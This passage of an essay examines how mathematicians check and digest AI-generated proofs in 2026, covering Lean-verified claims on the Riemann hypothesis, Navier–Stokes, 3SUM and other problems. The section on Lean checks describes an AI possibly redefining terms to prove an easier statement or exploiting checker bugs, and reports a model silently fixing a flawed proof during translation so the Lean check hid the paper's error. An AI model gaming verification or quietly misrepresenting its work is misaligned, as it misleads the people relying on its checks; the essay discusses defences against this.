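Both September teams built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Madrid. The method starts with a well-behaved flow and adds a small, rapidly varying correction, then a smaller and faster one, and so on without end. The corrections add up to a flow that blows up. The hard part is keeping the force smooth. In Tao (2026), *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term*, each correction is chosen to nearly solve the equations by itself, so it needs hardly any extra force.

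Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that around 10,000 of OpenAI's AI agents worked for 88 hours to find the proof, exchanging almost 5 million messages, and that another model formalized it in 17 more hours. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI put the cost of the computation at several million dollars. OpenAI acknowledged that rumours about Alpöge and Buckmaster's work had prompted the effort. Buckmaster and Alpöge had meanwhile rushed out three papers of their own because word of their progress had leaked, and Buckmaster apologised that one of them was "AI slop".

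The working record of those 88 hours contains 5 million messages, too many for anyone to read. Readers of older proofs could ask the author how they had thought of a step, but here the closest thing to an answer is somewhere in that record.

### 722 manuscripts in one day

On 6 October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that reported solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that the company withdrew three of the manuscripts less than a day later because of a sign error. None of the three had come with Lean code.

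About 45% of the manuscripts had Lean code, though it didn't always cover the main result. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), also on Xena, Buzzard counted 290 theorems with code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary along the way. OpenAI had not promised more. Buzzard's impression was that the company had published before some formalizations were finished.

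The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion", a phrase Constantin (2026) took up in *OpenAI maths release*. On Mastodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on one reader's impression that most of the papers, perhaps all, were hard even for experts to read.

If we assume that an expert needs two weeks of full-time work to read one manuscript carefully and report on it, all 722 manuscripts would take 1,444 weeks, or about 28 person-years without holidays. Readers can't yet skip the 45% with Lean code, but even if they could, the remaining 400 or so would take about 15 person-years.

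A hundred suitable readers could do twenty-eight person-years of reading in under 15 weeks. But the papers range over geometry, algebra, computer science and other fields, and for a given paper there may be only a handful of suitable readers, who have other work to do. They would also be reading only one company's output from a single day. I assumed two weeks per paper, which might be enough to referee one but may be too little to understand it. Thurston's readers, who were trying to understand his notes, needed three weeks for one section.

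### The Riemann hypothesis in November

The Riemann hypothesis is about the zeta function, which is first defined as the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + … . Every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way, so the sum equals a product with one factor, 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ), for each prime p. The function therefore carries information about the primes. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers s and ask where it equals zero. It is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which are called the trivial zeros. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that all the other zeros have real part ½. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that if he was right, the number of primes up to a given size stays as close as it can to its expected value.

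On 20 November Alpöge posted a four-page note on his website. "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis," he wrote (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*). There was no paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean, which also prove the same statement for Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that track, for example, the primes ending in 7. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). He had guided Claude as an expert for months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt.

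Torres also reports that, by coincidence, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that day. Masullo had written it without AI, and another number theorist, Brian Conrad, had already spent months on it. Readers using AI models took only about eight hours to find problems in the draft and report them to Vakil. By the next day, mathematicians knew that they could rely on Alpöge's proof, which they couldn't read, but not on Masullo's draft, which they could.

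### What a Lean check guarantees

Buzzard's post of 12 November listed four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one that an AI has written. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, answered all four for Alpöge's proof on 21 November, so it is a good example of how to apply them.

The first is whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean. Mathlib already had a definition of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted. Under that definition, the hypothesis is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a trivial zero (−2, −4, −6 and so on), then the real part of s is ½. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality, needed because the zeta function has no value there but a function in Lean has to return something everywhere.

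Formal statements can go wrong in small ways. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. This is false in Lean because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The slip is harmless, since nobody can prove a false statement. A slip that makes a hard statement easy would be worse, because an AI could then prove the easier statement instead of the intended one.

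How much a person has to read varies greatly. The Riemann hypothesis can be stated in one line using a trusted library. The company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's code proved the theorem. Presumably a wrong definition would have made the list wrong and the theorem false.

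The second question is whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This is mostly a matter of hardware. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology compiled all 175,187 files of the Riemann proof on the day it was announced. He used Anthropic's Claude Code, and an Anthropic model had helped write the proof, so it matters that dozens of other people also compiled the files and got the same result.

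The code must also prove that exact statement, not a different one that reads the same. Somewhere in the 17 million lines, an AI could have redefined a term in a way that made the statement easier to prove. To rule this out, people wrote a separate file that contained only the statement and imported only Mathlib. Two independent programs compared that statement with the theorem Alpöge had proved and found them identical.

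This is also the point at which to look at the axioms. Lean lets you add your own, and the following code compiles without complaint:

```lean
axiom shortcut : RiemannHypothesis
theorem riemann : RiemannHypothesis := shortcut
```

It "proves" the Riemann hypothesis by assuming it. Lean has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and here the list would include `shortcut`. When Sutherland ran the command on Alpöge's theorems, it listed only the three standard axioms. Roughly, the first lets you treat two statements as equal if each implies the other, the second lets you pick an element from any collection that isn't empty, and the third ensures that when you group objects by a relation, related objects belong to the same group. Ordinary mathematics uses all three constantly.

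A bug in Lean's core program, the kernel, could let a false proof through. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that such bugs were very rare for years, until AI models got good at finding them in 2026. Some people worried that an AI might exploit a bug instead of doing the mathematics, but Breitner had not seen an AI try this unless asked to.

The usual defence is to run several checkers by different authors, because they are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner had also just built a checker, con-leche, with a formal proof that it never accepts a false theorem, provided set theory is sound. Con-leche accepted the Riemann proof after three minutes and 15 seconds. Lean's kernel and several other checkers also accepted it.

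After these checks, anyone who still doubted the proof would have to question set theory, the one-line statement or the definitions it relies on, or suppose that unrelated programs had all failed in the same place. The communities were justified in declaring "full confidence" in the proof, which had received a kind of scrutiny that no human referee has ever given a long proof.

### The paper that comes with the code

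A Lean check verifies only the Lean proof, so if an AI has also written a paper, the paper can still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a schoolbook example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to translate into Lean a bad proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The proof wrongly factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original equals 1. The model quietly found the right factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a correct Lean proof. Anyone who relied on the Lean check to verify the written proof would have accepted a wrong one.

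Bastounis and his colleagues found similar gaps in OpenAI's September result on Navier–Stokes. At one point the paper bounds a function and its first m derivatives using m + 4 derivatives of another function. The matching Lean code needs m + 5 because it sums a different series. This bound is weaker, but it is enough for the Lean proof. For another estimate, both the bound and the argument differ. Bastounis and his colleagues accept that the Lean code establishes the theorem, and they don't claim that the paper is wrong, but they object that nobody has verified the paper's own proof.

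They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully into Lean is, in general, harder than the halting problem, the standard example of a problem no computer program can solve in every case. The result covers all possible texts, including perversely ambiguous ones, so it doesn't rule out experts comparing a particular paper with its code.

The gap matters for anyone who wants to digest an AI proof, because they will work from the paper, which is the part they can read. The paper's argument may be one that no machine has checked, so they would have to referee it as they read. Alpöge's proof has no paper, so this problem doesn't arise for it.

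### Why a checked proof can stay unexplained

Lean's kernel checks whether the rules allow each step of a proof. It doesn't distinguish a step that contains a new idea from the routine steps around it. By the end of con-leche's run, the program had accepted 1,468,418 definitions, theorems and other declarations, giving the same verdict on each regardless of its importance.

Some parts of the proof are also plain calculation. Sutherland found five files with calculations so long that one checker hit its default limit, and he had to raise the limit and rerun them. As with the 25 sums of odd digits, a computer can confirm that these calculations are correct, but they don't explain why the results hold.

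Starting from the main theorems doesn't get a reader far, either. *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap* maps the whole archive and shows that two short files contain the entire claim. One states the theorems, and the other proves them by citing results from the remaining 175,185 files. The map also sorts the files by field of mathematics using an automatic classifier, but its labels agreed with a language model's reading of the same files only about half the time, so even the general subject of a given part is uncertain.

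Length is not the main obstacle, though. The Fermat code is 13 million lines long, nearly as long as the Riemann code, but mathematicians can explain its argument because people had already worked it out and taught it to each other. The November proof for Navier–Stokes falls between the two in how well mathematicians understand it. The proof uses a computer to construct a flow that almost solves the equations and repeats its own pattern at smaller and smaller scales, then shows that an exact solution lies close by. Tao found the paper technically readable and its strategy clear, but he still thought somebody needed to write it up properly.

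He had only a first impression of the Riemann hypothesis proof, which was that it seems to draw on the full power of the Langlands programme, a large set of links between number theory and other fields. He expected digesting it to take some time, but noted that this proof at least has a human author, Alpöge, whom people can ask.

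## How people have digested AI proofs so far

In July, Tao told an audience in Philadelphia that mathematics was very close to having a major result, proved and verified, that "no human can understand and explain" (Understanding AI, *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*). The Riemann hypothesis proof is now such a result, and by the end of November people had hardly begun to digest it. They had got much further with four other AI proofs, in geometry, the theory of algorithms, quantum computing and mathematical physics.

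### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be the same distance apart. You can rescale the picture to make that distance 1. A row of n points with gaps of 1 has n − 1 such pairs, and a square grid with the same gaps has almost 2n.

A shrunken grid gives more pairs. Among points with whole-number coordinates, twelve lie at distance 5 from any given point, because 25 equals both 5² + 0² and 3² + 4². If you shrink the grid to a fifth of its size, those twelve points are at distance 1. Every point away from the edges then has twelve partners, which makes almost 6n pairs in a large grid. With √1105 in place of 5, each of these points has 32 partners, and there are almost 16n pairs. Erdős used grids like these to show that the number of pairs can outgrow any fixed multiple of n. He conjectured that it can't grow much faster than n: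 for every ε > 0, the number stays below n¹⁺ᵋ once n is large enough.

In May an internal OpenAI model refuted the conjecture by constructing larger and larger sets of n points with at least n¹⁺ᵋ unit-distance pairs, for one fixed ε. OpenAI announced the result with comments from experts, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Nine mathematicians then published what they called a digested version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). They worked from a file in which people had already polished the model's exposition a little using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

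The main idea starts from Erdős's grid. Write the point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. The prime 5 then splits into two factors of equal length, 2 + i and 2 − i. To make a number of length 5 you multiply two of these factors, and you can choose them in three ways:

(2 + i)² = 3 + 4i, (2 + i)(2 − i) = 5, (2 − i)² = 3 − 4i.

Rotating each result by quarter turns gives all twelve points. If you use more primes that split, you have more choices, but the products also get longer, so the grid has to be bigger to contain them. The larger grid offsets most of the gain.

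The new construction keeps the primes fixed and enlarges the number system. In some larger systems, a single prime, such as 101, splits into f pairs of factors, where f can be as large as you like. With k + 1 choices for each pair, there are (k + 1)ᶠ combinations. Some are unusable, because a combination of factors in these systems doesn't always multiply out to an actual number. But if you choose the systems well, excluding these divides the total by at most Cᶠ, where C stays the same as f grows. So if k + 1 is large enough compared with C, the number of usable combinations grows with f. The resulting points lie in a space with many dimensions, and the last step projects them onto a plane while preserving the distances of 1.

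The AI proof was more complicated. It used many primes, with two choices for each factor pair, so all the primes had to split at once without the waste growing too fast. Will Sawin, one of the nine, noticed after reading it that one prime is enough if you use high powers of its factors. The group also found that Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had already constructed suitable number systems in which infinitely many primes split. Alon and colleagues call the AI's version of this step "unnecessarily subtle" in retrospect.

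Their own proof takes a few pages and assumes a first graduate course or two in algebraic number theory. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thought the checking had gone smoothly because the argument was so short, and that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details of a longer one.

All this took at most about five weeks. Thomas Bloom listed the problem among the top ten unsolved Erdős problems on 16 April, and OpenAI announced the refutation on 20 May.

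Others then improved the result. The example in the digested proof gives about n to the power 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸ pairs, just enough to refute the conjecture. Senger's *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026) reports that Sawin separately reached an exponent of 1.014114. On 21 May somebody asked on MathOverflow, a question site for mathematicians, what the true exponent was. *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) cites an answer from two days later and a further optimised example from 6 June. Senger had been stuck on the opposite side of the problem, trying to show that the number of pairs can't be too large, and released his unfinished notes because of the new interest. The AI proof drew people to the problem, unlike Thurston's theorems, which had driven people out of foliations.

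By 28 May a counterexample had disproved another old conjecture, about the sums and products of a finite set of numbers. Yanjiang (2026) explains in *Killing the Sum-Product Conjecture* that this counterexample also uses number systems of high degree. The shared method suggests, but doesn't prove, that one result led to the other.

The group also worked out why specialists had missed the construction. Sawin explains that if you pick any one larger number system and let the grid in it grow, you get Erdős's bound again. The obvious calculation therefore gives no reason to think that larger systems help. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems of limited size, but was discouraged from using larger ones because they are hard to control.

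Bloom asked whether the proof had taught people anything about geometry and answered "a moderated yes". The proof showed that deep number theory matters to this kind of geometric question more than people had suspected. But it introduced no new geometric tools, which proving the conjecture would probably have required.

### 3SUM and shortest paths

The second case is about how fast a computer can solve two textbook problems. The first, 3SUM, is to decide whether a list of n whole numbers contains three that add up to 0. For the list −7, −2, 1, 4, 9 the answer is yes, since −7 − 2 + 9 = 0. Trying every triple takes about n³/6 steps. A quicker way is to sort the list, take each number a in turn, and look for two others that add up to −a. You start with the smallest and the largest. If their sum is too small, you replace the smaller with the next one up, and if too large, you replace the larger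 with the next one down. This takes at most n steps for each a, so about n² steps in all.

The second problem, all-pairs shortest paths (APSP), is to find the shortest distance between every two junctions in a road network. A standard method takes each junction k in turn and checks, for every pair i and j, whether going through k is shorter than the best route found so far. For n junctions, that takes n³ checks.

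The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were that no algorithm could lower these exponents of 2 and 3, even slightly. Computer scientists used them to judge other problems. If a fast algorithm for a new problem would also give a fast one for 3SUM, they took the new problem to be hard too. But there was little evidence for the hypotheses themselves. In November, Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity, published a draft from two years earlier in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). The draft's main argument for the 3SUM hypothesis was that many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm.

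An internal Anthropic model refuted both hypotheses after an employee asked it to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions, which rely on a related problem being hard. The model instead found a faster algorithm for that problem, with no human input during the session. In September Anthropic shared the algorithm with Josh Alman of Columbia and Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, under a confidentiality agreement and with an offer of payment. They published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) on 5 October, so the digesting again took five weeks at most.

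The new exponents are 1.9992 and 2.9995. For a billion numbers, the old 3SUM method takes about 10¹⁸ steps. The new one divides this by a billion to the power 0.0008, or about 1.017, which saves 1.6%. It would halve the work only for a list of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers. These figures also ignore constant factors, which the authors describe as enormous. Nobody will run this algorithm to save time, so its value lies in what people can learn from it.

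The key step computes selected entries of a matrix product. Suppose there are N people and a much smaller number D of clubs, and you want to know how many clubs certain pairs of people have in common. Fast matrix multiplication gives the answer for all N² pairs in slightly more than N² steps. If you only need N²/√D of the pairs, comparing memberships one pair at a time takes D steps per pair, or N²√D in all, which is slower than using fast matrix multiplication on every pair. The new algorithm gives the answer for the chosen pairs in about N² steps divided by a small power of D, which is fewer than the total number of pairs.

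It does this by pruning an algorithm that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Coppersmith's algorithm breaks a matrix product into smaller products, breaks those up again, and so on, forming a tree. The new algorithm skips every branch that affects only unwanted pairs. This helps enough because Coppersmith's algorithm uses an unusually sparse identity by Arnold Schönhage, which makes the wanted pairs share so many branches that the new algorithm can skip the rest of the tree. Pruning most other fast multiplication methods would not help enough.

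Computer scientists had already found ways to turn 3SUM and APSP into questions like the one about clubs. They did this to argue that the club question must be hard, since 3SUM and APSP were thought to be. But the translations also work as algorithms, so when the club question turned out to be easier than expected, 3SUM and APSP did too.

Alman and Vassilevska Williams substantially changed the AI proof. They replaced the model's translation with published ones. Vassilevska Williams has said that the original also re-proved results it could have cited, left out many citations, and gave only a method that relies on random choices. The published algorithm for whole numbers makes no random choices. They also extended the method to questions that arrive one at a time after the algorithm has done some preparation, and this refuted three more conjectures.

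Their version also shows why the savings in the exponents are so small. The central algorithm lowers the exponent for an intermediate problem, Exact Triangle, by 0.0017, from 3 to 2.9983. The translation from 3SUM keeps only half of that saving, and the one from APSP keeps a third. The people who designed these translations needed only to preserve some saving, so until now they had no reason to make them efficient. Their version describes a few improvements that need little work.

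They also sorted other problems by how the refutation affects them. Some now have faster algorithms, such as measuring how much two tree diagrams differ. For others, the refutation only removed the evidence that they are hard. For instance, nobody knows a faster way to decide whether three of n points lie on a line, but the old reason for not expecting one no longer holds. The version of 3SUM with four or more numbers is unaffected.

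Anthropic used an internal model to prove the paper's main results in Lean after the paper was finished. This order helps readers because people had settled on the theorems and explained them before the model formalized them.

### The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture

In 2009, Scott Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed a conjecture about polynomials whose variables are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. They proposed that if such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies a good deal from input to input, at least one bit must have a noticeable influence on it.

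For degree 1 you can prove this in a few lines. Let p = c₀ + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ. The gap between the largest and smallest values of p is |c₁| + … + |cₙ|, so this sum is at most 1. If the bits are random, the variance of p is (c₁² + … + cₙ²)/4. Let m be the largest of the |cᵢ|. Each cᵢ² is at most m|cᵢ|, so the variance is at most m/4. Flipping the most influential bit changes p by m, which is therefore at least four times the variance. In higher degrees the effect of one bit depends on the others, so this argument no longer works.

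The conjecture matters for quantum computing. If a quantum algorithm looks up bits of its input T times, the probability that it answers "yes" is a polynomial of degree at most 2T in those bits. An ordinary computer could read the most influential bit, then the most influential remaining bit, and so on. If there is always an influential bit to read, the ordinary computer can soon predict the quantum algorithm's answer on most inputs. In that case, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions about random data with vastly fewer look-ups than an ordinary computer needs.

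In 2019, mathematicians thought that a 19-page paper by Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. In *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, Aaronson described his plan to read the paper in detail, understand every step and then blog about it. The proof turned out to be wrong. At the time, experts had to understand a proof like this to find out whether it was right.

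This November, mathematicians could rely on Lean to check a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. David Turturean had found the proof at the company Physical Superintelligence, with a research system that used a non-public Anthropic model. Aaronson (2026), in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, reported on 8 November that the proof had a Lean certificate and that human experts had also gone through and understood it.

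The day before, four of those experts, from MIT and Stanford, had finished an explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026). They organised the proof into a chain of four main steps. The conjecture follows from an inequality about influence, which depends on an inequality about pairs of inputs. The second inequality depends on what they call a routing lemma, whose main ingredient is a special case about opposite inputs. The overview starts from the conjecture and works down the chain, so readers know why they need each step. The full proofs then start from the bottom.

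Blanc and colleagues discuss how each step relates to earlier work, including Reimer's butterfly lemma (a known result in combinatorics) and a conjecture by Lovett and Zhang. This helps specialists get started, because they can see which steps resemble things they know. Blanc and colleagues took no payment from either company and don't intend to publish the explanation in a journal or at a conference.

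### Quantum Yang–Mills theory

Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. Its quantum version makes good predictions, but mathematicians had never shown that it is well defined in the four dimensions of space and time. Jaffe and Witten's *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* sets out the official Millennium Prize problem, which is to show that the theory exists and that it has a mass gap, meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a positive mass. This is the Arthur Jaffe who had argued with Thurston about rigour.

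On 26 October OpenAI released a Lean-checked AI proof of the first part, for the theory without matter particles. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang–Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). They also found that the earlier human work the proof relies on had not received proper credit. The mass gap was still open late that month.

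An expert verdict adds more here than for the Riemann hypothesis, which takes one line to state. To say that a quantum theory exists, you need a formal list of properties it must have, and someone who knows the physics has to judge whether the list is right. People outside the committee still need an explanation of why the theory exists, one they can follow and use.

### The tasks that make up digesting

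The work in these cases falls into five tasks: restating the proof in terms its readers know, isolating the key idea, simplifying, generalising and tracing sources. No case shows all five equally well, and AI helped with some tasks more than others.

Restating a proof requires knowing which details matter. Specialists usually describe fast matrix multiplication in the language of tensors, which are multi-dimensional arrays. Alman and Vassilevska Williams avoided that language, partly for the sake of outsiders and partly because it hides the sparse structure that makes the pruning work. They used Claude to help with writing, figures and checking details. Blanc and colleagues also used public Anthropic models to prepare their explanation.

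For isolating the key idea, Timothy Gowers, one of the nine who wrote about the unit distance proof, offers a useful test. He proposes to measure the difficulty of a proof by the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it, with an allowance for the expert's time. The hints for the unit distance proof might start like this:

1. Look for a counterexample.
2. Generalise the known grid construction.
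3. Try number systems of increasing degree, but keep the primes small.

Sawin suggested the third, and thought an expert would probably still need more help. But Gowers guessed that the full list would be fairly short. Nobody has written such a list for the Riemann hypothesis proof.

In the unit distance case, people could also read the model's reasoning. Arul Shankar reports that the model spent most of its effort looking for a counterexample and went through many ideas quickly. Then, in a paragraph that starts "Suppose optimistically that", it found the crucial idea and worked methodically towards the proof. This record helped because it was short enough to read, unlike the 5 million messages behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof.

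People have simplified the proofs by settling for weaker results. Blanc and colleagues accepted weaker exponents than the original proof gives so that the main ideas would stand out. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used Claude to generate algorithms with slightly better exponents, but left them out because they were much more complicated.

Generalising includes finding out where a method stops working. Sawin tried to extend the unit distance construction to three dimensions, and to the question of how few different distances n points can have. He found serious obstacles in both cases. In the second, each useful prime p improves the count by a factor of only about 1 + 1/p, which is too little to make up for the losses. So the construction works for unit distances partly because each prime there gives you many more choices, which you wouldn't learn from checking the proof.

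AI's record on tracing sources is mixed. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, complained that the OpenAI paper didn't properly cite a history of closely related ideas. She wrote that if a person had left out that work, readers would assume the person hadn't known about it, but a model is in some sense familiar with all of the literature. AI can be useful, though, when people ask it for a source. The same group thank ChatGPT for finding a convenient reference for one of their estimates.

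Vassilevska Williams used AI to find out how close her group had come to the 3SUM result. She had suspected for years that pruning would work, but the identities she and a doctoral student tried had failed. After publishing the paper, she gave two public Claude models the student's notes from 2023, Coppersmith's 1982 paper, and a paper stating related conjectures. Both models refuted those conjectures within half an hour. After one more prompt, they found the fast algorithm needed for 3SUM and APSP. When she left out the notes, each model failed three times.

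She concluded that her group had been about an hour of Claude's time away from the result. The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion, because she ran the successful version only once per model and knew by then which old paper to attach. But it suggests that an essential part of the idea was already in the notes.

Citing sources is fair, and it also helps readers understand a proof by showing which parts are new and where to find people who can explain the rest. If companies get the credit for ideas that specialists developed over decades, the specialists have less reason to stay and explain the proofs.

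### Proofs without a team of experts

These four proofs are among the year's most famous, which helped people digest them. Nine mathematicians wrote about the unit distance proof, two about 3SUM and APSP, and four about the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, while five sat on the Yang–Mills committee. That makes 20 experts for four results. At the same rate, the 372 problems in OpenAI's October release would need 1,860 experts, although some could take on more than one problem.

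The first two proofs also used ideas that the right specialists already knew. Wood believed that the nine mathematicians could have found the unit distance counterexample themselves if somebody had brought them together to look for one. Readers can digest a proof quickly when they already know most of its ideas, but many other AI proofs may be harder.

Some specialists have started digesting AI proofs without being part of a large team. In October, Dana Moshkovitz gave a talk on the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to certain problems. Aaronson (2026) notes in *Podcast about the Topic* that Moshkovitz had been working on the subject herself. A talk is a good sign by Tao's rule of thumb for publishing.

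David Harvey, of the University of New South Wales in Sydney, had got less far with one of the 722 manuscripts. It describes a way to multiply large whole numbers in fewer than n log n steps, which most experts believed to be the limit. Harvey was well placed to read it, as he had helped to find the method that reached that supposed limit. On 20 October, two weeks after the release, he called the result plausible in *On the recently proposed o(n log n) integer multiplication algorithm* (Harvey, 2026), but said he hadn't checked most of the details. He wrote the note himself, but relied on long discussions with Claude to understand the new algorithms.

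At least one website, Hexagon, now labels mathematics papers, including ones by AI, according to how well people understand them. It hosts Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), from late October, which refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, another standard assumption about which problems are hard for computers. The result has a Lean proof, but its label for human understanding is "some parts".

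## Objections to the advice, and the replies

AI may soon be able to digest proofs as well as find them, which would weaken the advice that mathematicians should leave the race to solve problems to AI and work on digesting proofs instead. It has already helped people write their explanations of the 3SUM and Aaronson–Ambainis proofs. Other critics worry about training, incentives and the power of AI companies, and some deny that there is a crisis. The critics have so far addressed the general position, not Manderscheid's essay, and most of them wrote before it appeared.

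### AI may learn to digest as well

The worry about machines that digest starts from the same reasoning as the advice itself:

1. Mathematicians should race less because AI is overtaking them at solving problems.
2. AI will soon overtake them at explaining and simplifying proofs too.
3. If being overtaken is a good reason to leave the first job, it is a good reason to leave the second.

András Juhász, a professor at Oxford, thinks the argument has already shifted once. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he recalls that most mathematicians used to prize problem solving, and many saw theory building as a means to an end. Now that AI has passed people at some kinds of problem, he hears that the problems were only proxies for theories, which AI can't yet build well. He warns that AI might soon get better at building them. If it does, digesting would be no safer than solving.

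The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Aaron Pixton of the University of Michigan wrote in August that 2026 was the year AI models began, on balance, to improve his understanding of mathematics, though the effect was still small (Pixton, 2026). The models mostly helped him write code and find papers. Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics. When one gives him a promising argument, he has two or three others check it for mistakes and then reads it critically himself, since their agreement doesn't prove it correct.

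Daniel Litt made a similar assessment in September. Models still struggled with intuition, theory building and finding the right questions, according to the summary of his interview in *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026). But he doesn't expect this to last. *The end of the age of heroes* (Noahpinion) quotes him as writing that the remaining kinds of high-quality research are "a matter of (not too much) time".

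Klowden and Tao hoped explaining would stay hard for AI because machines learn best where a computer can score the answer, and nobody knows how to score an explanation. Gowers's list of hints suggests a way to do it. A developer could have one model write hints for a proof, give them to a weaker model, and find the fewest hints that model needs to rebuild a proof that Lean accepts. This score might favour hints that suit models better than people, but it would still give AI something to train on, so I wouldn't count on explaining to stay hard for it.

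The best reply is that AI may explain proofs very well, but neither a teacher nor a machine can understand them for you. Kevin Buzzard told Fortune (2026) that to understand something is to "make it fit in your brain" so well that you could regenerate it from the idea. He can reject the claim that 131 × 137 is four million without a calculator, because the product of two odd numbers can't be even. A calculator would give the right answer, 17,947, but not this reason.

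The advice holds whether or not AI understands anything. Philosophers don't agree on what mathematical understanding is. An essay in Boston Review lists several recent accounts, including reconstructing the plan behind a proof and being able to carry out the reasoning. A model might understand a proof on either account, but you would still lack that understanding until you could do these things yourself.

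But this reply is more convincing for people who read explanations than for people who write them. Nine mathematicians wrote the digested version of the unit distance proof. If an AI had written it equally well, readers would have had the same work to do, but the nine would not have been needed. They would have lost a job, along with whatever they learned by rewriting the proof. Reading explanations is unlikely to replace that job, because students usually pay to do it and few people earn a living from it.

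### Who would pay for understanding

Kirwin Hampshire, a doctoral student, had already heard in July that mathematicians would always have a place appraising, presenting and appreciating AI's proofs. "Of course, under our system, no one is going to pay for this," he wrote in *The Dark Night of Mathematics*. Mathematicians also teach and referee, but he thinks their employers expect all this work to lead to good theorems. He imagined a few senior people keeping their jobs while beginners like him found time for mathematics in the evenings.

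A reader replied that computers hadn't killed chess and were helping people find new things in it. Borretti, in *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, explains that the comparison fails because hardly anyone wants to watch two computers play each other, so the machines aren't competing with human players. But people use mathematics to understand the orbits of planets and how drugs bind to proteins, and they have good reason to prefer a machine that does it better, faster and more cheaply. Chess is good evidence that people will go on enjoying mathematics, but we can infer little from it about whether they will be paid to do it.

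Benjamin Collas, a mathematician at Kyoto University, thinks institutions never knew how to pay for the shared understanding that mathematicians build as they work (Collas, 2026). In an August column in the Taipei Times, he called published theorems and proofs the "residue" of that communal knowledge and said AI had "called the bluff" of a system that counts papers. If he is right, universities paid for theorems and got understanding along with them, and they may not notice the loss of that understanding when the theorems come from AI.

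Aougab (2026), in *Navigating the AI crisis*, tries to rule out this outcome by defining mathematics as a human practice. He argues that if a society wanted only true theorems, it should divide its mathematics funding among people, computer models and planks of wood in proportion to how much truth each can produce. He finds this absurd because, by his definition, only people do mathematics. But a government could accept that definition and still prefer to buy theorems.

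In the comments on an Understanding AI article, one reader could imagine mathematics surviving as an endeavour but hardly as a profession. Another replied that most elite mathematicians already both teach and do research, so the balance could shift towards teaching. This is the most practical suggestion, and mathematicians would be paid for what they understand. But it assumes that students will want human teachers even if AI explains proofs better.

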